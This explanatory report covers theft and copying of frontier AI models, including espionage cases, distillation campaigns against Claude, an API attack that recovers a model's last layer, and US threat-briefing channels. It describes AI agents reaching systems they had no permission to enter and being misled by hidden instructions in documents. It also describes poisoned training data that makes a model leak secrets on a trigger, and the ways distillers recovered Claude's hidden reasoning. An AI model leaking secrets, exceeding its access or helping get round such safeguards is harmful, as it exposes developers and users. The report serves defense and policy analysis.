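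In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found insufficient evidence that Ding "knew or intended" at the time that the Chinese government would benefit, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

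Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has treated the case as a matter of foreign policy. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that in October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. A court and a government can reach different conclusions without contradiction because sanctions don't require proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone meant to help Beijing.

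Ding took no weights, but the documents he stole described how to build and operate the kind of computers a thief would need to run a stolen model, on a very large scale. The case also shows how long an employee with ordinary access can keep copying files. But a weight file is far larger than those documents, so the case is weaker evidence that someone could steal a large model's weights the same way.

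### The reports of 2026

On October 13, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites a court filing that alleged Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

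These are allegations. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* notes that prosecutors charged Alfozan only under a law on secret recordings and did not accuse him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". The article also quotes Randy Watt, a security consultant whose firm sells threat assessments, who guessed that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there".

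Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted RAND's list to training methods, added surveillance inside a company's own buildings as a separate route, because a microphone can pick up a conversation about how to train a better model but can't record a weight file. Someone looking for OpenAI's methods may not have needed surveillance. Five unnamed people told NDTV that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that employees had complained about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection.

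Another approach is to apply for a job at the developer. Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the filing warns of states and competitors putting pressure on employees after they join. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have a reason to mention every danger they can think of. But Anthropic reported the false identities as something that had already happened, which is a stronger claim than a warning, though it doesn't show that any of the applicants got near the weights.

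### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* covers the period up to December 2025. Neither the Alfozan case nor Anthropic's account of false applicants involves stolen weights.

The lack of public cases is decent evidence against a theft by criminals, who would probably sell the weights or post them online. It is much weaker evidence against a theft by an intelligence service, because the victim may never notice and the state would have good reason to keep quiet. A company that discovered a theft might also keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the intrusion into its forum.

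### How AI changes the attacker's costs

RAND classifies attackers by their people, skill and time, and AI can replace some of each. In 2024, RAND suspected that spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one particular person, would be one of the first attacks to benefit from AI. A human used to have to put some effort into each good message, but a language model can write thousands of them. RAND also marked seven of the 38 attack routes as likely to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, password guessing, and social engineering, the wider practice of tricking people into giving access.

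Anthropic published a more direct example in November 2025. It said a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

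Chinese officials regularly deny such charges, saying that they come without evidence and that China opposes hacking. Outsiders usually can't tell who is right, because the accusing company or agency tends to keep most of its evidence secret. In this case, the claim about how the attackers worked is easier to accept than the claim about who they were, because Anthropic could see what its own model was doing.

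If an AI really can do 80 percent of the work, two people could do what used to take ten, so a team not much larger than RAND's OC2 could run an operation of OC3 size. This is a rough upper limit, because the remaining 20 percent may be the part that needs the most skill. A model that is good at finding unknown software flaws would also lower the cost of zero-days, which have so far been too expensive for small attackers. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain.

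AI is much less help in matching the other advantages that states have. It can't provide a criminal group with legal cover, a tap on a telephone network, or an agent who has worked at the company for five years. So its main effect, at least at first, is probably to strengthen weaker attackers, while the most capable states run more operations with the staff they have.

### AI systems as insiders

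AI also creates a new kind of insider threat at the companies that develop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's own AI tool to look up executives' plans, which suggests how useful such a tool could be to a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that the finished model collects secrets or sends them out when it encounters a certain trigger.

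An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may be a threat even without an attacker behind it. During 2026, developers' own agents reached external systems they had no permission to enter. An agent that does research inside a frontier developer may have credentials, access to code and a connection to the machines that hold the weights, much like a human employee. An outsider cannot bribe it or threaten its family, but may be able to mislead it with instructions hidden in a document it reads, and a company may run thousands of copies with the same weakness. RAND wrote its five classes with human attackers in mind, and such an agent does not clearly fit any of them.

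## Can a closed model be copied without stealing its weights?

A rival can copy many of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which needs only the model's answers. American developers and the US government say that Chinese companies have done this to American models on a very large scale. Researchers have also used an API to recover a small part of a model's actual weights.

### How distillation works

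The distiller starts by choosing prompts that cover whatever the new model should learn, such as fixing software. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt, similar to ones the company had seen, that instructs the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send such a prompt once, but distillers send variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

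Next, the distiller collects the answers and as much of the reasoning behind them as possible. Recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can teach the new model how to reach an answer, so developers hide them or show only a summary, and distillers look for ways around this. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more technical method that Moonshot and DeepSeek used. Claude's API returned a reference code in place of the raw reasoning, so that later requests could build on that reasoning. The two companies saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the code back into the full text.

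The third step is filtering, in which the distiller throws out answers that are wrong, empty or repetitive. Computer code can be checked automatically by running tests on it. A model can also do the checking. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days.

Finally, the distiller trains the second model, the "student", on what is left. The training works as it does for any language model, except that the text comes from the first model, the "teacher". The training program adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller:

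loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the student gave it 0.9. The loss therefore falls as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher wrote.

A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric. Such scores are useful for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

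### What the student gets

In January 2025, DeepSeek published an example of legitimate distillation. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its own R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which is about twenty times its size. So a distilled model can come close to the original on a skill that the examples cover well. But the smaller model was already capable before this training, and a distiller needs such a model and the chips to train it.

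The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or architecture, or the filters around a hosted model. It learns the teacher's refusals only if the distiller leaves them in the training data. It may also pick up abilities that nobody aimed for. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures.

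Just Security notes that the gain from a particular campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being copied and the company copying it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo about distillation in which he also promised to share intelligence with US developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. But he also conceded that they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China "can never get ahead" by distilling. That would be true of a company that did nothing else, but a company can distill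 several models and then improve the result through its own training.

Distillation is less serious for the developer than theft in two ways. A distiller needs access to the model, so a model that few people can use is much safer. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. The developer also receives every request and may notice the copying while it is happening. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

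### Recovering weights through an API

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an API can also give away some of the weights. Their attack targets the last layer, which turns a list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × (list of h numbers)

Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns, the columns of W, and h is much smaller than the vocabulary. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, two prompts would normally give two independent lists of five scores, and the list from any third prompt would be a mixture of those two. With a real model, the attacker sends somewhat more than h prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent. That number is h, the model's width. Standard algebra then gives W "up to symmetries", meaning that many versions of W would produce the same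 scores if the layer before changed to match, and the attacker can't tell which one the model uses.

The APIs returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of scores. But they let customers raise or lower the score of any token, for example to ban a word. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared among the visible ones, read its probability and correct for the increase. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the full list.

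Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, for less than $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. They told OpenAI and Google about the attack, and both companies then changed their APIs to make it harder. One defense they proposed is to refuse requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

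The last layer is a tiny part of a large model. In Kimi K3, with a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, it would have about 1.1 billion weights, or 0.04 percent of the total. The earlier layers apply functions that aren't simple multiplication, so the same algebra doesn't recover their weights. Someone who copied the last layer would learn something about the model's design but couldn't run the model, so distillation is the greater concern for a closed developer.

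### How distillers get access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so distillers there mostly go through resale proxies known as "transfer stations". A proxy's operator opens thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards or stolen API keys, and resells access at a discount. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Some operators also save and sell their customers' exchanges, and SenseTime bought such transcripts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

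In February, Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
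| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that they were active on all 92 days. The exchanges add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February figure. That doesn't prove distillation grew twelvefold, because the periods and companies differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Exchanges also aren't always training examples, since Alibaba, for instance, used Claude to help build its own research systems.

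Zhipu also tried to collect hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which it thought had weaker protection. A filter that blocks dangerous requests can also make dangerous skills harder to copy, at least until the distiller finds a less protected model.

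### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government's most detailed account so far is advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8. It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

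| Company | When | US models named | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; two Gemini 2.5 previews; four GPT-4 variants and GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, math |
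| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, images |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude 4 models; five GPT-5 versions | Step 4: coding, agents |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

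The agencies describe an operation designed to be reliable and cheap. Software routes each request through whichever account, cloud service or reseller is available, strips out identifying details and switches to another route if the model's developer blocks the first. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among many developers.

Several warning signs follow from this. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) list these:

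- use around the clock, with none of the pauses of a human working day
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately
- an unusual ratio of subscriptions to API use, or one subscription with the traffic of a whole company
- groups of accounts with similar payment details or coordinated timing
- sudden changes in the data that identify a user
- thousands to millions of requests on a single topic

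The agencies recommend three immediate actions:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behavior, using signs like those above.
2. Subtly change the answers that go to suspected distillers, so that they gain less.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud providers and resellers, because each of them sees only part of a campaign.

SecureWorld points out that the third action needs competing companies to cooperate, and that the agencies don't say who would organize this or what legal protection the companies would have.

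### Why give worse answers instead of closing accounts?

If a developer closes a distiller's account, the distiller knows at once that it has been caught. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. A developer can instead leave the account open and make the answers less useful, so that the distiller keeps paying and may train its model on poor material. This works only while the distiller doesn't notice, so the agencies advise against telling the account holder. They also report that distillers check answer quality to detect such defenses.

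The developer can have the model shorten its reasoning, reach a correct answer by a different route each time, or vary its style. It can also quietly send the request to a weaker model, or use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs. Help Net Security notes that more noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate.

Detecting distillers can harm honest users who look like them. Like a distiller, a company that processes documents overnight uses a model around the clock, and a research group that tests models sends thousands of similar questions. Suppose a developer has a million heavily used accounts, of which distillers run 5,000. Its detector catches 95 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 4,750 distillers' accounts and 9,950 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flagged accounts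 would belong to honest users.

Those customers would pay full price for worse work and wouldn't know to appeal. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a developer can do this only if it knows who they are. SecureWorld observes that other heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers have become worse. An honest customer loses little from a change of style but much more from a weaker model, so it would make sense for developers to keep the harsher methods for accounts they are nearly certain about.

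Anthropic describes more visible measures. It blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, and it can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. A customer banned by mistake at least finds out. Anthropic also has Claude summarize its reasoning for all users, which makes stolen transcripts less useful but means that honest users see less of the reasoning too.

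### China's reply

The day after the advisory came out, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's request for comment.

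The ministry is right that distillation is common. American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation* mentions that OpenAI has also pointed to xAI's use of model outputs. The charge of double standards also has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say their work was illegally used for training. But the ministry's point about common practice doesn't answer the agencies' complaint, because they accept distillation as a legitimate technique and object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of the terms of use.

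### How good is the evidence?

The agencies name companies, dates and models, but their section on attribution contains no logs, account records or explanation of how they traced the traffic. Anthropic gives more detail. It says it matched internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests, that some of this data fit the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. Some of the agencies' details, such as MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February report, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

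Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can use without a false account because OpenAI published its weights. They also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's report, which came out the same week, doesn't confirm this. It describes only one attempt to distill its Fable or Mythos-class models, by Zhipu, and its account of Moonshot names Opus. The agencies may have other sources.

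The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Scale alone is weak evidence for this, since DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 15 billion distilled tokens would be about a thousandth of that. But a small amount of good data late in training can make a large difference, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need evidence of how well the models would have done without it.

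The agencies make a fairer point when they call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research, but many people quoted it as the whole cost of the model. The agencies don't give their own figure.

The claim that Beijing was "likely" aware of the activity is an inference, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence for it in the advisory. Saying that Beijing knew about the activity is also a weaker charge than saying it directed it.

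### The reported Chinese inquiry

Anthropic's September report may also have caused trouble in China for two of the companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, because if it is right, they sent sensitive Chinese data to an American developer. The report says that both silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and the customers thought Kimi had answered them. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed working passwords or keys from several major Chinese firms.

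*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials have questioned staff at both but have not decided on a penalty. Neither company has commented publicly, and Stan's outlet has not verified the report. Alibaba is not the focus, although its campaign was by far the largest, which suggests the regulator is worried about data leaving China rather than about distillation.

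If the report is accurate, at least one part of the Chinese government takes Anthropic's account seriously enough to investigate it, even though the Commerce Ministry calls the American claims groundless. An inquiry doesn't prove the account, since the regulator may be checking whether it is true. It also doesn't show whether Beijing knew about the distillation, because officials could have known that companies were copying American models without knowing that Chinese customers' data was going to Anthropic.

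## How do governments brief AI developers on threats?

The September advisory on distillation was the most public kind of threat briefing, because anyone could read it. Governments also send restricted notices to groups of companies, contact individual companies that attackers have already targeted, and hold classified sessions for a few people. More secret briefings can include more detail, but fewer people in the company are allowed to hear it, and outsiders often learn only that a briefing took place.

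### From public notices to secret sessions

A published advisory reaches everyone at little cost, including small developers that officials would not think to contact. Attackers can read it too, so agencies leave out anything that would reveal how they detected the attackers, which is often what defenders most want to know.

Some notices go only to selected companies. For example, the FBI sends FLASH reports, which contain technical details from its investigations, and Private Industry Notifications, which describe a threat more generally. It publishes some of them and restricts others. Governments and companies use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely a recipient may share a notice. TLP is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks. The examples in the last column are invented.

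| Label | Who may see the information | What an AI developer might receive |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of an employee who may be working for a foreign service |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | An internet address to look for in the company's records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A flaw that also affects companies whose security the recipient manages |
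| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of how false job applicants get through interviews |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public advisory |

A TLP label is a request from the sender. Leaking classified information is a crime, but a company that ignores a TLP label mainly risks not getting future notices. The labels can also cause problems for a developer that rents its computers. Under AMBER, a company may inform its clients, whom FIRST defines as those who receive security services from it. But a cloud provider that hosts the company's weights is a supplier, so the company has to ask the sender before passing the warning on.

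If an agency learns that an attacker is targeting a particular company, it can warn that company directly. A 2013 executive order requires US agencies to write unclassified reports about such threats and send them to the target quickly. The intelligence agencies also have a formal "duty to warn", but it covers only threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. Whether a developer hears about a plan to steal its weights therefore depends largely on what the agencies think they would lose by warning it.

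Even a direct warning may reach someone who doesn't act on it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into its network. The New York Times later reported that the call went to a technical-support contractor, who wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI and did little about it. A developer can avoid this by giving the FBI a named contact in advance.

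The FBI also gives defensive briefings, often before anything has happened. An agent tells executives or staff that a foreign intelligence service may approach them, what an approach usually looks like (such as a recruiter's message or a paid invitation to a conference), and whom to call. Some briefings are much the same for every company. Others concern one person and are delicate, because if that person is already helping a foreign service, the briefing would alert them to the FBI's interest. In those cases, the FBI may tell only the head of security, or nobody, until it knows more.

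The most detailed briefings are classified and take place in rooms built to keep out listening devices. Attendees normally need a security clearance, which involves a long background check and is generally open only to US citizens, though agencies can sometimes give a person access for a single meeting. Frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad, so the engineer who knows best how the weights move around the company may not be allowed in. An executive who does attend can't explain the details to that engineer and may have to order a change without giving the reason.

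### One warning from start to finish

The following example is invented. Its indicator, a piece of technical evidence that points to an attacker, is the internet address 203.0.113.57, which comes from a block reserved for examples.

On March 11 the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts messages between three hackers who work for a foreign intelligence service. The hackers have rented a server at that address to receive files from the "big cluster" of an American AI company, and they plan to get in through the account of a technician at one of its cooling-equipment suppliers. They tested the connection on March 1. The NSA doesn't have what the hackers said in person or on other apps, so it starts with only part of the plan.

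Analysts then have to decide what the messages mean. The "big cluster" could be the servers that hold the weights, or it could be a test system with nothing valuable on it. They judge that it is "likely" the former. US intelligence agencies use such words on a fixed scale, where "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. If the September advisory used this scale, it put the chance that Beijing knew about the distillation at 55 to 80 percent. The company will hear the word "likely" but probably not the alternatives the analysts considered.

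Next, officials remove the sources and methods, or anything that could show how the NSA got the information. Only the three hackers know about the technician's account, so if the company closed it the next morning, they would realize that someone was reading their messages. The officials therefore write a less secret version, known as a tear line because it used to go below a line where the reader could tear the page. It says that a foreign actor may use a supplier's access to reach an AI company's computers and may send data to 203.0.113.57. The supplier's name is the most serious omission in this example, because the company has hundreds of suppliers and doesn't know which one to check.

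On March 27, sixteen days after the intercept, an FBI agent reads the tear line to the company's head of security and marks it AMBER+STRICT. The agent has seen only the tear line, so can't answer questions about it.

The company searches its records for the address. It keeps detailed connection logs for only 21 days, so its record of the March 1 test is already gone. It finds two later connections from one of its machines, which sent out 40 megabytes in total. That is about one 35,000th of the size of a model like Kimi K3, too little to contain the full weights but enough for a list of passwords. The traffic may also be innocent, because hosting companies often put several customers behind one address. The security team blocks the address and examines the machine. The hackers can rent another server within minutes, whereas losing the technician's account would have set them back much further.

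In the last step, the company reports back to the FBI. Its lawyers remove customer data and anything that might be used in a lawsuit, and the company sends the times and sizes of the two connections. The analysts can then conclude that their judgment was probably right and look for the same pattern at other companies. If the company had kept quiet, they would have learned nothing from their warning.

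A classified session could have included the supplier's name. The company would still have had to act on it without alerting the hackers, perhaps by making every supplier reset its passwords on the same day. The government and the company would have needed to do some planning together, which a one-way notice doesn't allow.

### American channels before 2026

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. In April 2024, the center published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, together with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from four allied countries. The guidance is mostly for organizations that run models built by someone else, but it also includes advice to keep the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. It is general, standing advice, not a warning about a particular attacker.

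In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that treated the theft of American AI as an intelligence problem. According to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain the results of American AI work. Biden gave intelligence officials and the National Security Council's staff 90 days to review whether US spying priorities did enough to identify such threats. He also gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to list the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Both deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the first by two days. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

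CISA's AI collaboration playbook, from January 2025, mainly covers information that companies send to the government. It describes what to send the agency about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and how the agency may share that information. CISA developed it through two exercises with AI companies and other agencies. The playbook is voluntary and relies on the TLP labels and on the 2015 law described below.

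In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, electric utilities and other industries already have such centers, where members report attacks and get warnings based on everyone's reports. The new center would share AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it would mainly serve the hospitals and power companies that use AI. In a separate item, the administration asked defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

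### NSTM-4

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios issued a White House memo on distillation, officially named NSTM-4 (short for National Security and Technology Memorandum, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*). The memo is more a public promise of briefings than a briefing, because Kratsios addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, as Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) notes.

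Kratsios's main promise, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, was to tell US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". He also promised to help companies coordinate their defenses, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memo doesn't name any of the companies behind the campaigns, according to Defense One (2026). But Just Security mentions reports that, the day after the memo, the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The first official public list came in the September advisory. It is harder to establish what US developers heard in the months between. ASIS International asked the White House for details of its work with the private sector and got no reply, according to its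 article *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

The promise covers only distillation, but developers depend more on the government for warnings about weight theft, which they may not notice themselves.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

Trump signed two more documents in the first week of June. The June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from theft as one of its aims. Most of its instructions concern other matters, mainly defending government computers and the hacking abilities of new models.

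The order creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury Department, to find and verify software flaws and get fixes to the people who need them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a place to centralize information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, but the order itself mentions only vulnerabilities. It is not a channel for threat briefings, so a developer might learn from the clearinghouse that its login software has a flaw without learning that a foreign service is using that flaw against it.

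The memorandum of June 5 deals with the protection of AI companies more directly. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump instructs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. They are to work through the AI Security Center, and the partnerships may include:

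- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which a team plays the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The last item is fairly concrete, because the NSA already offers defense contractors free services, including a filter that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious sites, scans for weak points visible from the internet, and unpublished NSA intelligence. An AI developer with the same support would get some warnings as automatic blocks, without anyone having to read a notice.

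Help with vetting could also be valuable, since a company can check an applicant's references but not whether an intelligence service has a file on them. The memorandum doesn't specify how far this help would go, though it would presumably have to stop well short of letting employers search government files.

The partnerships were due within 120 days, by October 3, 2026. The memorandum says agencies "may" offer the kinds of help it lists, so they can choose which to provide. It doesn't require them to publish their partners' names or what the briefings contain. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. An agency could therefore use an exception to keep warning a developer whose contract it would otherwise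 have to end.

NSPM-11 also replaced Biden's memorandum, which called for a review of how well intelligence agencies identified foreign spying on American AI. In the public text of NSPM-11, Trump instead tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. An agency that mostly studies how good Chinese models are may not learn who is trying to break into an American company, and so may be unable to warn of the attempt. However, Trump also ordered a classified annex, and outsiders can't tell whether it covers spying on American AI.

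### What the 2015 law protects

Much of this sharing is done under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The act covers two kinds of information. "Cyber threat indicators" describe an attack or a weakness, as the address in the invented example does, and "defensive measures" are ways of stopping one.

The law directs the government to set up procedures for getting such information to companies quickly, including classified indicators for people with clearances. For companies that share information in turn, it removes several legal worries. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) list the main protections:

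- Nobody can sue a company for monitoring its own systems or sharing indicators as the law allows.
- Competitors can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation between them.
- The public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests.
- A company keeps its trade-secret rights and attorney-client privilege in what it shares.
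- The government may use the information only for limited purposes.

Those purposes are mainly cybersecurity, but the law also lets the government use the information against certain crimes, including espionage and theft of trade secrets. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The law does not oblige anyone to share information or act on a warning.

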